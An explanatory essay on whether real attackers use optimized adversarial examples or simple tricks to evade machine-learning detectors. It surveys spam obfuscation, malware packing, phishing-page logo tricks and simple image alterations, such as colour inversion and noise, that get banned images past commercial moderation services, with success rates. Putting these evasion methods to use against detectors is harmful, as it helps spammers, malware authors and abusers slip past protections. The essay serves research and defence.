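# Did Real Attackers Use Optimized Adversarial Examples or Simple Evasion Tricks?

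## What separates an optimized attack from a simple trick

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Its best-known result is that an algorithm can compute a small change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a model get the input wrong. Researchers have published thousands of papers on such attacks. Spammers, phishers and malware authors have spent about two decades getting past filters that use machine learning, but it isn't obvious that they ever needed the algorithm. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients* that they mostly guess. Whether that is right depends on the evidence and on how we distinguish computing from guessing, which is less clear-cut than the terms suggest.

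### Scores, thresholds and budgets

A typical detector turns an input, such as an email or a PDF file, into a list of numbers (for example, how often each word or keyword occurs), combines them into a single score, and compares the score with a threshold. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first released in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues write the list as $x$ and the score as $g(x)$. Their detector flags the input as malicious if $g(x)$ is zero or higher and otherwise lets it through. Training on labelled examples determines $g$. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes $g$ by tampering with those examples. In an evasion attack, the attacker can change only $x$.

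An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a model get it wrong. Many papers use a narrower definition. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) coined the term for images with changes that a person can hardly see, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used it for inputs with "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". Both restrictions are less useful to people who defend real systems. *Craft Adversarial Data*, an entry in ATLAS, the public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the US non-profit MITRE maintains, allows for changes that a human would notice. A spam email, for example, can read very oddly and still work.

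Under the broad definition, a misspelled drug name in an email is an adversarial example, and real attackers do use such misspellings. The dispute is about whether they also use optimized attacks, in which an algorithm chooses the change by computing or estimating its effect on the model's output. A simple trick is a change that the attacker chooses by guesswork or knowledge of the trade, without such an algorithm.

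In symbols, an optimized attack on an input $x$ with true label $y$ looks for the change $\delta$ (the perturbation) that solves

$$\max_{\delta} \; L(f(x+\delta),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon$$

where $f$ is the model, $L$ measures how wrong its output is, and $\epsilon$ is a budget, the largest change the attacker may make. For a detector facing a malicious input, "more wrong" just means a lower score. Biggio and colleagues therefore minimize $g(x')$ over all versions $x'$ of the attack that lie within a distance $d_{\max}$ of the original. What counts as distance depends on the medium. For an image it may be the largest change to any one pixel; for spam, the number of words the spammer can alter before the pitch stops making sense. Some changes are off the table altogether: adding objects to a PDF is easy, but removing them tends to corrupt the file.

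Szegedy and colleagues instead searched for the smallest change that flips the label. This is useful for measuring how fragile a network is, but it is a poor plan for an attacker. Biggio and colleagues point out that a defender can catch an input that barely crosses the decision boundary by slightly adjusting the threshold. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) describe the idea that adversarial examples should be minimal as the main misconception about evasion.

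The usual way to solve the problem is to follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input moves the score fastest. The algorithm of Biggio and colleagues computes the gradient at the current input, takes a small step against it, pulls the result back inside the budget if the step went too far, and repeats until the score stops falling. Goodfellow and colleagues cut this down to a single step,

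$$\delta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

which moves every pixel up or down by exactly $\epsilon$, whichever increases the error. Repeated steps typically do more damage than one, and *Evasion Attacks* (2026) credits later work by Madry and colleagues with making the repeated version a standard baseline.

### A linear spam filter

Suppose a mail filter scores each message by adding up a fixed weight for every word, and blocks any message that scores above 0. In this illustrative example, a message scores 3.2. An attacker who knows the weights adds the three words that most strongly indicate legitimate mail, which have weights of −1.5, −1.1 and −0.9. The score drops by 3.5 to −0.3, and the message gets through. Choosing words by their weights is already a gradient attack, because the gradient of a linear score is its list of weights.

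Another spammer knows none of the weights and pastes in twenty words common in real letters. The weights of these words happen to average −0.2, so the score drops by 4.0 to −0.8, and this message also gets through, by a wider margin.

The guessed message's only disadvantage here is its length. It is even slightly more robust than the computed one. If the filter's owner moved the threshold from 0 to −0.5, the filter would catch the computed message and still pass the guessed one, though an attacker with the weights would soon find a fourth word. The computed message does better when there is room for only three extra words. With that limit, the guesser gets the score down only to 2.6, and the filter blocks the message. At −0.2 a word, the guesser needs seventeen words to get below zero.

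Knowing the weights therefore lets an attacker get the same effect with a smaller change, which matters little unless something limits the size of the change. It matters a great deal for images, and Goodfellow and colleagues explain why with the same linear arithmetic. Suppose an image has $n$ pixels, the weights have average size $m$, and the attacker may change each pixel by $\epsilon$. A computed change moves every pixel in the direction given by the sign of its weight, so the contributions add up to $\epsilon m n$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and their expected effect is zero. If the weights are all about equally large, a typical random change moves the score by only about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$. For a 28-by-28-pixel picture of a digit, which has 784 pixels, the computed change is then about 28 times as strong as a typical random one.

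Szegedy and colleagues found a similar gap between random noise and computed changes to images of handwritten digits. Accuracy was still 51% under random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits. Computed changes about a sixteenth as large reduced the targeted models' accuracy to zero.

This argument doesn't apply to the spammer with twenty words, because he can guess which words will help. Anyone who reads email knows roughly which words belong in an ordinary letter, whereas nobody can tell by looking whether a given pixel should get lighter or darker. The guess still works only if the filter gives those words some weight. Biggio and Roli describe countermeasures from before 2010 that spread the weight more evenly over many words, so that an attacker had to change more of them. In the example, that mainly hurts the attacker who knows the weights, because if every good word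 is worth −0.2, both attackers need seventeen words.

### The first gradient attacks

Biggio and Roli trace the field back to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen words could get spam past a linear classifier. The attacks changed the words with the largest weights first. For some years researchers hoped that nonlinear models would be harder to evade. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector. They credited the nonlinearity, but the strategy failed because it was suited to linear models. Biggio and colleagues then used the gradient to build an attack that suited nonlinear models as well.

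Their experiment used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDFs, and detectors that the team trained itself, which counted about 100 structural keywords per file. The attack could only add keywords. With full knowledge of the detector, it needed five to ten additions to get almost every malicious file past a linear support vector machine, a common classifier of the time that works like the spam filter above. The nonlinear version took more additions. Neural networks resisted plain gradient descent best, seemingly because their score is almost flat far from the threshold, which leaves the gradient too small to guide the search. Adding a term that pulled the files toward known harmless ones allowed the search to progress again.

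The team also tested an attacker who did not know the detector's weights and had only 100 files for training a surrogate model, a stand-in used to prepare the attack. Evasion was only slightly less likely, though this attacker still knew which features the detector used and what type of classifier it was, and could see how the detector classified the 100 files.

Against the linear detector, the algorithm kept adding the same keyword, usually "/Linearized", because it had the largest weight. A malware author who knows this no longer needs the algorithm. They could also tell other malware authors to add "/Linearized", and the resulting files would look the same as the ones the algorithm produced.

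Szegedy and colleagues came to computed changes at about the same time, while trying to understand what image networks learn. They found that almost invisible changes to an image could change a network's answer, though they had expected this to take a visible change to the object or its background. This result, much more than the malware work, drew many researchers into the subject.

### Six methods, from blind change to gradients

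Attackers differ in how much they know about a model and how many queries they can make. A query is one input sent to a live system to see how it responds. Their methods can be ordered roughly by how much they use the model's actual behaviour to choose an input.

| Method | How the attacker picks the change | What it takes | Optimized? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind change | Alters something without knowing how the model will react | Almost nothing | No |
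| Trade knowledge | Relies on what people in the business know about filters | Experience | No |
| Trial and error by hand | Sends a version, looks at the result, edits it, sends it again | Some queries and patience | Borderline |
| Automated search by queries | Has a program choose each new version from the answers to earlier ones | Many queries | Yes |
| Preparation on a surrogate model | Optimizes against a stand-in, then sends the result to the target | Data or a similar model | Yes |
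| Gradients on the target | Computes the change from the target's own parameters | The model itself | Yes |

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, treats blind changes as the practical threat in that domain because outsiders can neither see the model nor query it. But an attacker usually still needs some idea of what the detector measures. Biggio and Roli give the example of a malware author who pads a file with code that never runs. This may help against a detector that analyzes the file's contents, but it has no effect on one that monitors the program as it runs.

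Trial and error by hand is hard to classify. MITRE's *Manual Modification* groups it with trade knowledge, describing attackers who change the parts of an input they suspect the model relies on until something works. But a person who deletes one sentence at a time and resubmits the message is estimating how each change affects the output, as a search program does. The main difference is volume, since a person gives up after dozens or hundreds of attempts and a program can keep going. The exact boundary is a matter of convention, so conclusions shouldn't depend heavily on it.

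An attacker can run an automated search without inside knowledge of the target, but has to query it. MITRE's *Black-Box Optimization* describes such attacks as generally less effective than gradient attacks on the target and as requiring more queries, which the victim may be monitoring.

A surrogate avoids most of that exposure if the attack transfers, meaning that an input prepared on one model also fools another. According to MITRE's *Black-Box Transfer*, this depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target. In the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, examples prepared on one model caused error rates of 2% to 87% on the others. The 87% came from two linear models that differed only in a training setting. Between two small neural networks, the rates were 6.6% in one direction and 20.3% in the other.

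According to MITRE's *White-Box Optimization*, computing gradients on the target model is the most effective method, but it requires full access to the model, which an outsider rarely has. Outsiders can still optimize without computing gradients. For example, a program that makes random edits to a malware file and keeps whichever version scores lowest is running an optimized attack. Evidence that attackers don't compute gradients can easily be mistaken for evidence that they don't optimize, which is a stronger claim.

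### Three kinds of evidence

Only evidence from attacks in the wild, meaning attacks that real attackers carry out for their own ends, directly shows what attackers do. It is also the least complete kind of evidence, because it covers only the attacks that defenders caught and chose to talk about, and misses those that worked and went unnoticed.

Researchers' demonstrations on deployed systems show that a method works on a real product, but not that a criminal would go to the trouble of using it. Experiments like the PDF study are even further from real attacks, because the team built the target as well as the attack.

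In competitions to evade detectors, contestants choose their own methods, so we can learn more about human behaviour from contests than from most papers. But contestants play for points. In a 2021 phishing contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, four teams achieved a perfect score, using between 320 and 9,982 queries. The rules rewarded using few queries, whereas a phisher may care far more about hours of work.

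MITRE has begun to sort its catalogue in a similar way. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced ratings for each technique: "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. PromptRiskDB, a third-party website that reproduces the catalogue, lists manual modification as realized (PromptRiskDB's *Manual Modification*) and gradient attacks on the target as only demonstrated (PromptRiskDB's *White-Box Optimization*). These ratings fit the view that real attackers guess, but they are weak evidence for it, because a single known incident is enough for "realized" and the ratings don't measure how common a method is.

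All three kinds of evidence are easier to interpret when attackers explain their method, as researchers and contestants often do. Criminals mostly don't, so investigators have to work backwards from the spam message or phishing page. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that it is extremely difficult to prove whether such a sample came from a gradient computation or an educated guess.

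## Cheap changes to spam, malware and banned images

Spam is the easiest kind of attack to reconstruct because anyone who receives a message can look at its source. The programmer John Graham-Cumming read a lot of spam while improving POPFile, his free program for sorting email. *The Spammer's Compendium* (Graham-Cumming, 2003) described eleven tricks he had come across. *SPUTR* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) put the number at 55 and proposed a standard way of naming them.

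### What the filter reads and what the recipient sees

POPFile uses naive Bayes, a method that compares how often each word occurs in the user's spam with how often it occurs in the mail the user wants. In logarithms, the score of a message with words $w_1, w_2, \dots$ is

$$S = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{wanted})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(w_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(w_i \mid \text{wanted})}$$

and a positive score means that the message is more likely to be spam. This is a linear filter whose weights come from counting words. Suppose, as an illustration, that "mortgage" is 50 times as common in a user's spam as in her wanted mail. The word then adds $\ln 50$, or about 3.9, to the score. The filter has no record of "M0RTG4GE", so that spelling adds roughly nothing. The spammer has removed 3.9 points without knowing that the weight was 3.9.

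Most of the tricks Graham-Cumming described are variations on this. They change what a simple filter extracts from the message's source but leave the advertisement readable.

| Trick | What the spammer does | What a simple filter extracts | What the recipient sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised spelling | Swaps letters for digits or accented letters, or puts asterisks between them | Strings with no history | A word that is easy to recognize |
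| Split words | Puts an HTML comment in the middle of "millionaire" | Two meaningless fragments | The whole word |
| Vertical slicing | Cuts the text into columns and puts each column in a table cell | Scraps of one to three letters | Normal lines of text |
| Hidden text | Adds random words in white on a white background | Extra words unrelated to the pitch | Blank space |
| Pasted news | Puts a news report inside an invalid HTML tag | A long run of ordinary words | Only the pitch |
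| Decoy version | Sends an innocent plain-text version along with the advertisement | Both texts together | The advertisement |
| Picture only | Links to an image of the pitch | Almost no words | The pitch |

To use any of these tricks, a spammer has to know roughly how filters read a message and how mail programs display it. He can check the display by opening the message. Some of the tricks still took skill. Graham-Cumming thought the vertical slicing showed that spammers had smart people working for them.

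His countermeasures mostly made POPFile read a message the way a mail program would display it. POPFile deleted HTML comments before looking for words, rejoined letters separated by a repeated character, skipped tags that a browser would skip, and compared the text colour with the background colour. None of this changed the statistical method. Graham-Cumming concluded that parsing messages was the hard part and that the Bayesian classifier worked well. He had no good solution yet for messages consisting of a script that wrote the real text only when the recipient opened the mail.

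Virus Bulletin, a security publication that later hosted the catalogue, sorts the tricks by purpose. Some obscure bad words or stop the filter from splitting the text into words. Others add randomness so no two copies of a message match the same stored fingerprint. It describes only one trick, adding good words, as a way to confuse a statistical filter. Optimized attacks target the learned part of a detector, but much of what spammers did would have worked equally well against a plain list of forbidden words.

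Good words added to spam do exploit a filter's learned weights, but the spammers Graham-Cumming observed seem to have been guessing which words would work. One message contained a news report about weapons inspections in Iraq, which he thought the spammer had picked because similar words were likely to appear in people's regular email. Another included a passage on the letting of vacant farms, apparently from an old treatise on public finance. It seems unlikely that anyone had computed that this text would work, or had even thought much about the recipient. POPFile also learned from each user's own mail, so there was no single model for a spammer to test against. Large mail providers were more exposed, since a spammer could open an account and send test messages to it.

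Graham-Cumming noted that a few guessed words hidden in a message were unlikely to mislead the classifier, and that reusing them gave the filter a new way to recognize the spammer's mail. Reusing a misspelling has the same effect. Ordinary correspondents sometimes write "mortgage" but never "M0RTG4GE", so once a user has marked a few such messages as spam, the misspelling counts against a message more heavily than the correct spelling did. The spammer then needs another misspelling, but there are many to choose from and inventing one takes almost no effort.

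Putting the text in a picture removed the words that filters read. POPFile could still treat the domain names in the image links as words, but reading text off images was too slow for most mail servers of the period. Mail providers blocked many linked images, so spammers attached the pictures to their messages instead. When providers began matching attachments against known spam images, spammers randomized each copy. These real attackers made small changes to images to defeat a detector, much as in the academic attack, but they did not need to compute the changes. The detector checked whether two images were the same, so random changes worked as well as computed ones if they were big enough to break the match.

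### How long the tricks lasted

If filters learn each trick, tricks should disappear over time. Calton Pu and Steve Webb looked for this in *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006), using messages from SpamArchive, a project that gathered spam from many sources. They ran the messages through SpamAssassin, an open-source filter that applies hundreds of tests to each message, and tracked the share of each month's spam that triggered each test. They used 495 tests and an average of 38,889 messages a month, according to *Spam Construction Trends*, in which Irwin and Friedman repeated the study on their own spam.

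Pu and Webb sorted the tests into three groups. For 236 of them (48%), the share of matching spam fell to zero or close to it, which they called extinction. Another 64 (13%) matched a steady share of spam through the end of the period, even though the filter could detect the feature they tested for. The remaining 195 (39%) fluctuated heavily or showed a mixture of trends.

Irwin and Friedman analyzed 169,274 messages collected from South African mail servers between July 2003 and August 2007. They classed 316 of their tests (about half) as extinct, 197 as persistent and 111 as fluctuating. The extinct share is close to the original study's, but I don't put much weight on the agreement.

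 Pu and Webb had not published their sorting rules, so Irwin and Friedman wrote their own. They let $f(s,t)$ be the share of month $t$'s spam that sets off test $s$, and added up the changes from month to month:

$$c(s) = \sum_{t=1}^{M-1} \lvert f(s,t) - f(s,t+1) \rvert$$

Tests with a high total counted as fluctuating. Of the rest, those that matched nothing in the final month or had hardly ever matched anything counted as extinct. With an average of 3,385 messages a month, a rare trick could easily be missing from the final month by chance. The two studies also used different versions of SpamAssassin, and only 383 of the 795 tests in the older version remained in the newer one.

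The extinction of some spam features fits the idea that spammers drop what filters catch. Irwin and Friedman suggest something similar, that spam evolves beyond the reach of a test and the older form dies out. The counts alone can't establish this, because some of the tests examine technical details of how a message was sent, and those could disappear simply because spammers switched mailing software. Other features survived for years despite a public test for them, which is also hard to explain as a simple arms race. Perhaps enough recipients had weak filters that changing wasn't worth the trouble.

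If filters did drive the extinctions, spammers as a group were responding to the detectors, though slowly and without precise measurement. Each spammer could still have been guessing, or copying whatever seemed to work for others. The tricks also didn't have to become more elaborate. In *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, Graham-Cumming (2004) recalled predicting a year earlier that spam would get simpler and use less trickery. He thought this was happening, but more slowly than he had expected.

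### Packed malware

A malware author also has to get a file past a detector without spoiling it, but here a computer has to run the result. Packing disguises the whole program at once. A packer compresses or encrypts an existing program and stores it in a new file with a short routine for restoring it. When the victim opens the file, the routine rebuilds the original code in memory and runs it, so the malware does what it did before. Some packers reveal only a fragment of the code at a time, which also leaves the malware's behavior unchanged.

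A static detector examines a file without running it, and may use its headers, the system functions it imports, readable strings and short sequences of bytes. After packing, many of these features come from the wrapper. Malware authors adopted packing because it defeats signatures, the stored patterns of known malware. They did so long before machine learning was common in antivirus products, so any success packing had against learned detectors was a by-product.

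Developers of harmless programs use packers too, often to protect intellectual property. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) reported that among files a security company had collected from customers around the world, about 75% of the malicious ones were packed, as were as many as 50% of the harmless ones in some periods. A detector that blocks every packed file would therefore block a lot of legitimate software.

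The team tested whether a static classifier can still tell packed malware from packed harmless programs. They collected 50,724 Windows programs found in circulation: 33,681 packed malware, 12,647 packed harmless and 4,396 unpacked harmless. They then packed these programs again with nine commercial or free packers and one of their own, producing another 341,444 files of known origin. They extracted 56,543 features from each file. The reported results come from a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Neural networks and support vector machines gave similar results.

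Their first classifier trained on packed malware and unpacked harmless programs. It wrongly flagged 2.6% of new harmless programs that were unpacked, but 23.4% of those that were packed, because it had partly learned to detect packing. In a more extreme version, the team packed all the harmless training files with one set of packers and the malicious ones with another, then swapped the packers for the test. Accuracy fell to between 0.01% and 12.57%, far worse than guessing, because the classifier was recognizing the packer.

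Packing hid less than many experts assumed when the classifier had a better training set. When the team trained it only on packed files, spread evenly over the nine packers, it missed 11.2% of the malware and wrongly flagged 12.2% of the harmless programs. Packers leave traces of the original program, and these helped the classifier even though they often had little to do with what the program did. UPX, a popular free packer, keeps one imported function from each library the program uses, and most of the packers preserve headers in the part of the file that holds icons and other resources.

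The classifier made more mistakes on packers it had not seen. When it was trained on the nine packers and tested on packed programs from circulation, it missed about 42% of the malware. This is the more realistic test, since malware authors often prefer custom packing routines. But an unfamiliar packer doesn't always help the attacker. When the team left one of the nine packers out of training and tested on that packer alone, the classifier never missed more than 4.5% of the malware. Instead, it wrongly flagged harmless programs, including 83% of those packed with kkrunchy. An attacker who changes packers without testing the result could therefore make a file more likely to be flagged.

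Encrypting the whole program comes closest to removing its static features. The team's own packer did this, leaving only a standard wrapper and what looked like random data. The classifier still labeled 72.7% of these files correctly, mainly because the harmless programs in the collection tended to be larger. Accuracy fell to 50%, no better than chance, when the team removed file size and a measure of randomness and chose the features again from a balanced set.

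Commercial products had similar trouble. In February 2019 the team submitted 6,000 harmless and 6,000 malicious programs per packer to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus engines. They looked at six engines that, according to public descriptions, used machine learning on static features alone. Depending on the engine and packer, these flagged 67% to 92% of the harmless programs and missed 9% to 34% of the malicious ones. For programs packed with PELock, a commercial packer, one engine's verdicts had almost nothing to do with whether the program was malicious, since it flagged 81.5% of the harmless programs and 81.7% of the malicious ones.

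Packing made these engines nearly useless for telling malware from harmless programs, but most packed malware still set off an alarm. Packing helps an attacker more if the vendor or customer starts tolerating packed files to avoid false alarms. Products can also watch a program while it runs, and Aghakhani and colleagues recommend combining that with static analysis.

Malware authors have sometimes disguised the packing as well. Encrypted data looks random, and detectors often use this as a warning sign. They measure it with entropy,

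$$H = -\sum_{b=0}^{255} p_b \log_2 p_b$$

where $p_b$ is the share of bytes in the file that have the value $b$. The maximum is 8 bits per byte. As an illustration, if a file scores 8 and its author doubles its length by adding zeros, the score drops to about 5. According to Aghakhani and colleagues, the Zeus malware family inserts selected bytes to keep the entropy low, both for the file as a whole and for its separate sections. Its authors needed to know that defenders measure entropy, but they didn't need access to any particular detector.

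Researchers have also evaded malware classifiers by adding harmless content to malicious files, much as spammers paste innocent text into spam. Aghakhani and colleagues picked byte sequences and strings that were more common in harmless programs and added them to 2,494 malicious files that their best-trained classifier had caught. With an average of 34 additions, 2,483 of the files evaded it. They also describe another group of researchers who fooled the AI-based engine of the security company Cylance by appending strings from an online game to malware such as WannaCry. In both cases, the additions don't change the malware's behaviour. Cylance could not easily fix the problem, because games share many traits with malware, including measures against reverse engineering, and a stricter engine would flag more games.

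### Altered images and moderation services

Someone who wants to post a banned image also has to keep it recognizable, as phishers do with the logos they copy onto fake login pages. Social media platforms screen uploads automatically, and many can now buy this screening from large AI companies instead of building their own. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) tested three such services: OpenAI's omni-moderation (which OpenAI says is built on GPT-4o), Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch.

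The team tried seven alterations that any image library can perform and that use no information about the service. Three are fixed: converting the image to grayscale, inverting its colours, and swapping its red, green and blue channels. The other four have adjustable strength: two kinds of blur, random noise on every pixel, and "salt and pepper" noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white.

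To compare the services, the team submitted 1,000 unaltered pornographic images to each one, and each flagged more than 900. They counted an attack as successful only if the service flagged the original and passed the altered version, so images that a service missed from the start could not inflate the results.

For alterations whose strength could be adjusted, they also limited the damage to the picture. They measured the damage with a standard index of structural similarity, on which an unaltered copy scores 1, and for each image chose the strongest tested setting that kept the score above a given minimum. The noise figures below are for a minimum of 0.6.

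| Alteration | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale | 1.8% | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| Swapped colour channels | 3.1% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Inverted colours | 44.0% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 45.5% | 31.7% | 30.4% |

*Share of flagged pornographic images that passed after alteration, from Alecci and colleagues.*

Inverting the colours does no lasting damage to a picture because the viewer can undo it exactly by inverting them again. It worked against Amazon almost half the time. Noise permanently degrades the picture, but it got nearly a third or more of the images past every service. Random noise is much less effective than a computed change of the same size, but an uploader can add more of it.

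Noise succeeds much more often if the uploader can keep trying. In a separate test on OpenAI's service, the team dropped the similarity limit and increased the noise strength step by step. Every flagged image passed at some tested level of random pixel noise, and 99.6% passed at some level of salt-and-pepper noise. For half of the images, about 40% of the maximum strength or less was enough. These figures apply to an attacker who can see the verdict at each step, so the table is a better guide to what someone can achieve without feedback. Some of the images that passed may also have been too damaged to be useful.

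Results also depended on the content. The team tested OpenAI's free service on two further collections. In a set covering sexual content, violence and self-harm, inverting the colours got 34.7% of flagged images past the service, about four times the rate for the pornographic images. Self-harm images in that set got through most often and violent ones least. The rate was 21.5% for a collection of hateful memes, but this is weak evidence about hate speech, because the service checks for hate only in text. It had flagged only 1,337 of the 11,605 memes before their colours were inverted, presumably for sexual or violent content.

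The study shows that current commercial services, including one built on a large general-purpose model, are still vulnerable to alterations that take a line or two of code. It doesn't measure how many uploaders use them, since the researchers made all the alterations themselves. They also ran no optimized attack for comparison, so it is unclear how much optimization would have raised a success rate of 30% or 45%, or how much less visible it could have made the changes.

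## The search for optimized attacks in phishing pages and incident records

The moderation study used alterations that researchers had picked. Learning what attackers pick requires collecting the inputs they send. Apruzzese and colleagues tried this in 2022, first with incident reports and then with phishing pages.

Their paper grew out of a July 2022 seminar on the security of machine learning at Dagstuhl, a German conference centre for computer science. Kathrin Grosse opened the seminar with a survey of practitioners' views on defending against adversarial attacks. The general view was "Why do so?" Apruzzese and colleagues recall in their slides that participants from industry kept saying "Real attackers guess." A week later, Giovanni Apruzzese and Fabio Pierazzi began to wonder on a call whether that was true. They wrote the paper with four people who worked at Meta, Norton and the security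 firm Robust Intelligence.

The title answers the question without qualification, but the authors are more careful in the text. They claim that phishers rely on low-effort, effective methods that are "unlikely to result from gradient computations", and they acknowledge at the end that some attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

### Incident collections

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about AI systems that failed or caused harm. In August 2022 it held more than 1,600 reports. Apruzzese and colleagues searched it and got 2 results for "evasion" and 6 for "adversarial machine learning". They found no evidence of a real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples in the academic sense or from gradient computations.

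This keyword search is weak evidence about how attackers work because it finds only reports that use the keyword. A journalist covering an online scam is unlikely to call it adversarial machine learning, and few people would report one more phishing email to an incident database. Spammers used misspellings and hidden text for years, and the search would probably have missed nearly all of that. The low counts mostly suggest that evasion of any kind seldom gets into such a database, so they are not evidence that attackers guess at evasions rather than compute them.

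Collections devoted to security are also small. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, combined earlier reports with new ones and found 32 AI security incidents. Many happened because an organization had neglected established security and privacy practices, which fits the view that attackers choose easy methods. But published accounts usually leave out crucial details about the company and its system, so the attacker's goal is often unclear. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that existing incident reporting doesn't meet the needs of AI security, even though attackers increasingly exploit weaknesses in AI systems.

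Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) looked more closely at individual cases in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They started with the case studies in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue and dropped those with no independent account of the details. They also dropped attacks that relied on human effort alone, such as the one on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist messages. After adding some well-known papers that claimed to show practical attacks, they had eight cases.

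| Case | What happened | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance malware detector | Strings that the product trusted made malware look harmless | Security researchers |
| Proofpoint spam filter | A copy of the filter served to prepare messages for the real one | Security researchers |
| Patterned sticker on a hat | A computed pattern kept a system from recognizing the wearer's face | Academics |
| Speaker verification | A computed sound, played during speech, let the wrong person pass | Academics |
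| Translation service | Answers to many queries served to train a copy of the model | Academics |
| Leaked face recognition data | A badly configured server exposed training data and code | No known attacker |
| Search results | Google accused Microsoft's Bing of copying its results | A competitor, which denied it |
| Chinese tax office | Deepfakes made from stolen photos passed a face check on invoices | Criminals |

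*The eight cases that Raff and colleagues examined.*

For each case, they asked what would limit the risk in practice. They considered whether the attacker could have reached the same goal more easily, and whether the attack would have served a real attacker's purpose at all. The sticker, for instance, might fool the face recognition system, but it would also draw attention to someone trying to avoid it.

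Only the tax office case is clearly a crime for profit. The thieves obtained $77 million by imitating people whose photos they had stolen. They used machine learning, but making a face look alive doesn't require searching for changes that mislead a particular model. So although several of the eight cases involve optimized attacks, none is a documented case of a real attacker using one. The list can't show how common such attacks are compared with simple tricks, because Raff and colleagues excluded purely human attacks from the start.

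All three collections date from 2022 to 2024, so they don't cover later attacks. The phishing study is more informative because it examined what attackers had made.

### One hundred evasive phishing pages

A leading cybersecurity company let Apruzzese and colleagues examine the usage logs of its phishing detector. The detector combines several image classifiers, including ones that match logos to brands, compare how pages look and find input forms. Phishers can't query it directly. They could subscribe to the company's product, open their own pages and wait to see whether they were blocklisted, but this would be slow and wouldn't reveal the detector's score.

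The detector scores how likely each page is to be phishing. The company uses the score to block or allow pages automatically and sends the uncertain ones to human analysts. The team limited its search to the 40 domains that phishers imitated most in July 2022. The detector processed hundreds of thousands of inputs that month and marked 9,174 as uncertain.

Two researchers searched the screenshots of these uncertain pages for possible adversarial examples. They worked independently, met regularly to settle disagreements, and stopped once they had 100 candidates. They had looked at about 4,600 pages by then, so about 2% qualified. The detector was uncertain about the others because they differed too much from its training data. For example, some showed a new logo, and some imitated sites such as Netflix, where the background keeps changing. Most of the detector's uncertainty therefore seems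 unrelated to deliberate evasion.

The two reviewers then sorted the 100 candidates by tactic.

| Tactic | Pages | How it can disturb detection |
|---|---|---|
| Company name style | 25 | Different lettering no longer matches the brand's stored logo |
| Blurry logo | 23 | Soft edges make letters and shapes harder to recognize |
| Cropping | 20 | Part of the name or logo is missing |
| No company name | 16 | There is no name to read |
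| No visual logo | 13 | There is no emblem to match |
| Different visual logo | 12 | The emblem isn't one the detector associates with the brand |
| Logo stretching | 11 | Letters and shapes have the wrong proportions |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 | Overlapping forms, or a grid of forms or pictures, hide the usual layout |
| Background patterns | 8 | Texture behind the logo makes its outline harder to pick out |
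| "Log in" obfuscation | 6 | Spellings such as "Passwrd" hide the words that mark a login form |
| Masking | 3 | Something covers part of the name or logo |

*Counts from Apruzzese and colleagues. They add up to 147 because some pages used more than one tactic.*

Cropping, masking, stretching and blurring interfere with optical character recognition (OCR) software, which reads text in an image. If OCR can't read "PayPal" in the logo, the detector loses one of its best clues about which company the page is imitating. Phishers have used tricks against OCR for decades. Removing the clue altogether is even simpler, and six of the pages had neither a logo nor a company name.

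These flaws don't look like the output of a gradient attack on an image, which would typically spread small changes over many pixels. Some of them may not be attempts at evasion, either. A phisher who enlarges a small copied logo will get a blurry one, and a careless page designer may stretch or crop a logo by accident. The table lists flaws found on pages that confused the detector, and some phishers may not have known that those flaws helped them.

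The tactics also don't rule out an automated search without gradients. A program could try twenty strengths of blur against a surrogate detector and keep the one with the lowest score. The result would look the same as a logo blurred by hand.

### What uncertain pages leave out

The detector would have allowed any optimized page that convincingly passed as harmless, and nobody would have sent it to an analyst. The 9,174 pages therefore could not include such pages, however common they were.

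To see how much this could matter, let $q$ be the share of evasive pages that attackers optimized. Let $u_o$ be the chance that an optimized page gets an uncertain score, and $u_s$ the chance that a page with a simple trick does. The share of optimized pages among the uncertain ones is then

$$\frac{q\,u_o}{q\,u_o + (1-q)\,u_s}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that attackers optimize 10% of evasive pages, and that pages using simple tricks get an uncertain score 30% of the time, while optimized pages get one only 2% of the time because they nearly always pass as harmless. The formula then implies that optimized pages make up about 0.7% of the evasive pages with uncertain scores. A random sample of 100 pages from that group would contain no optimized page almost half the time.

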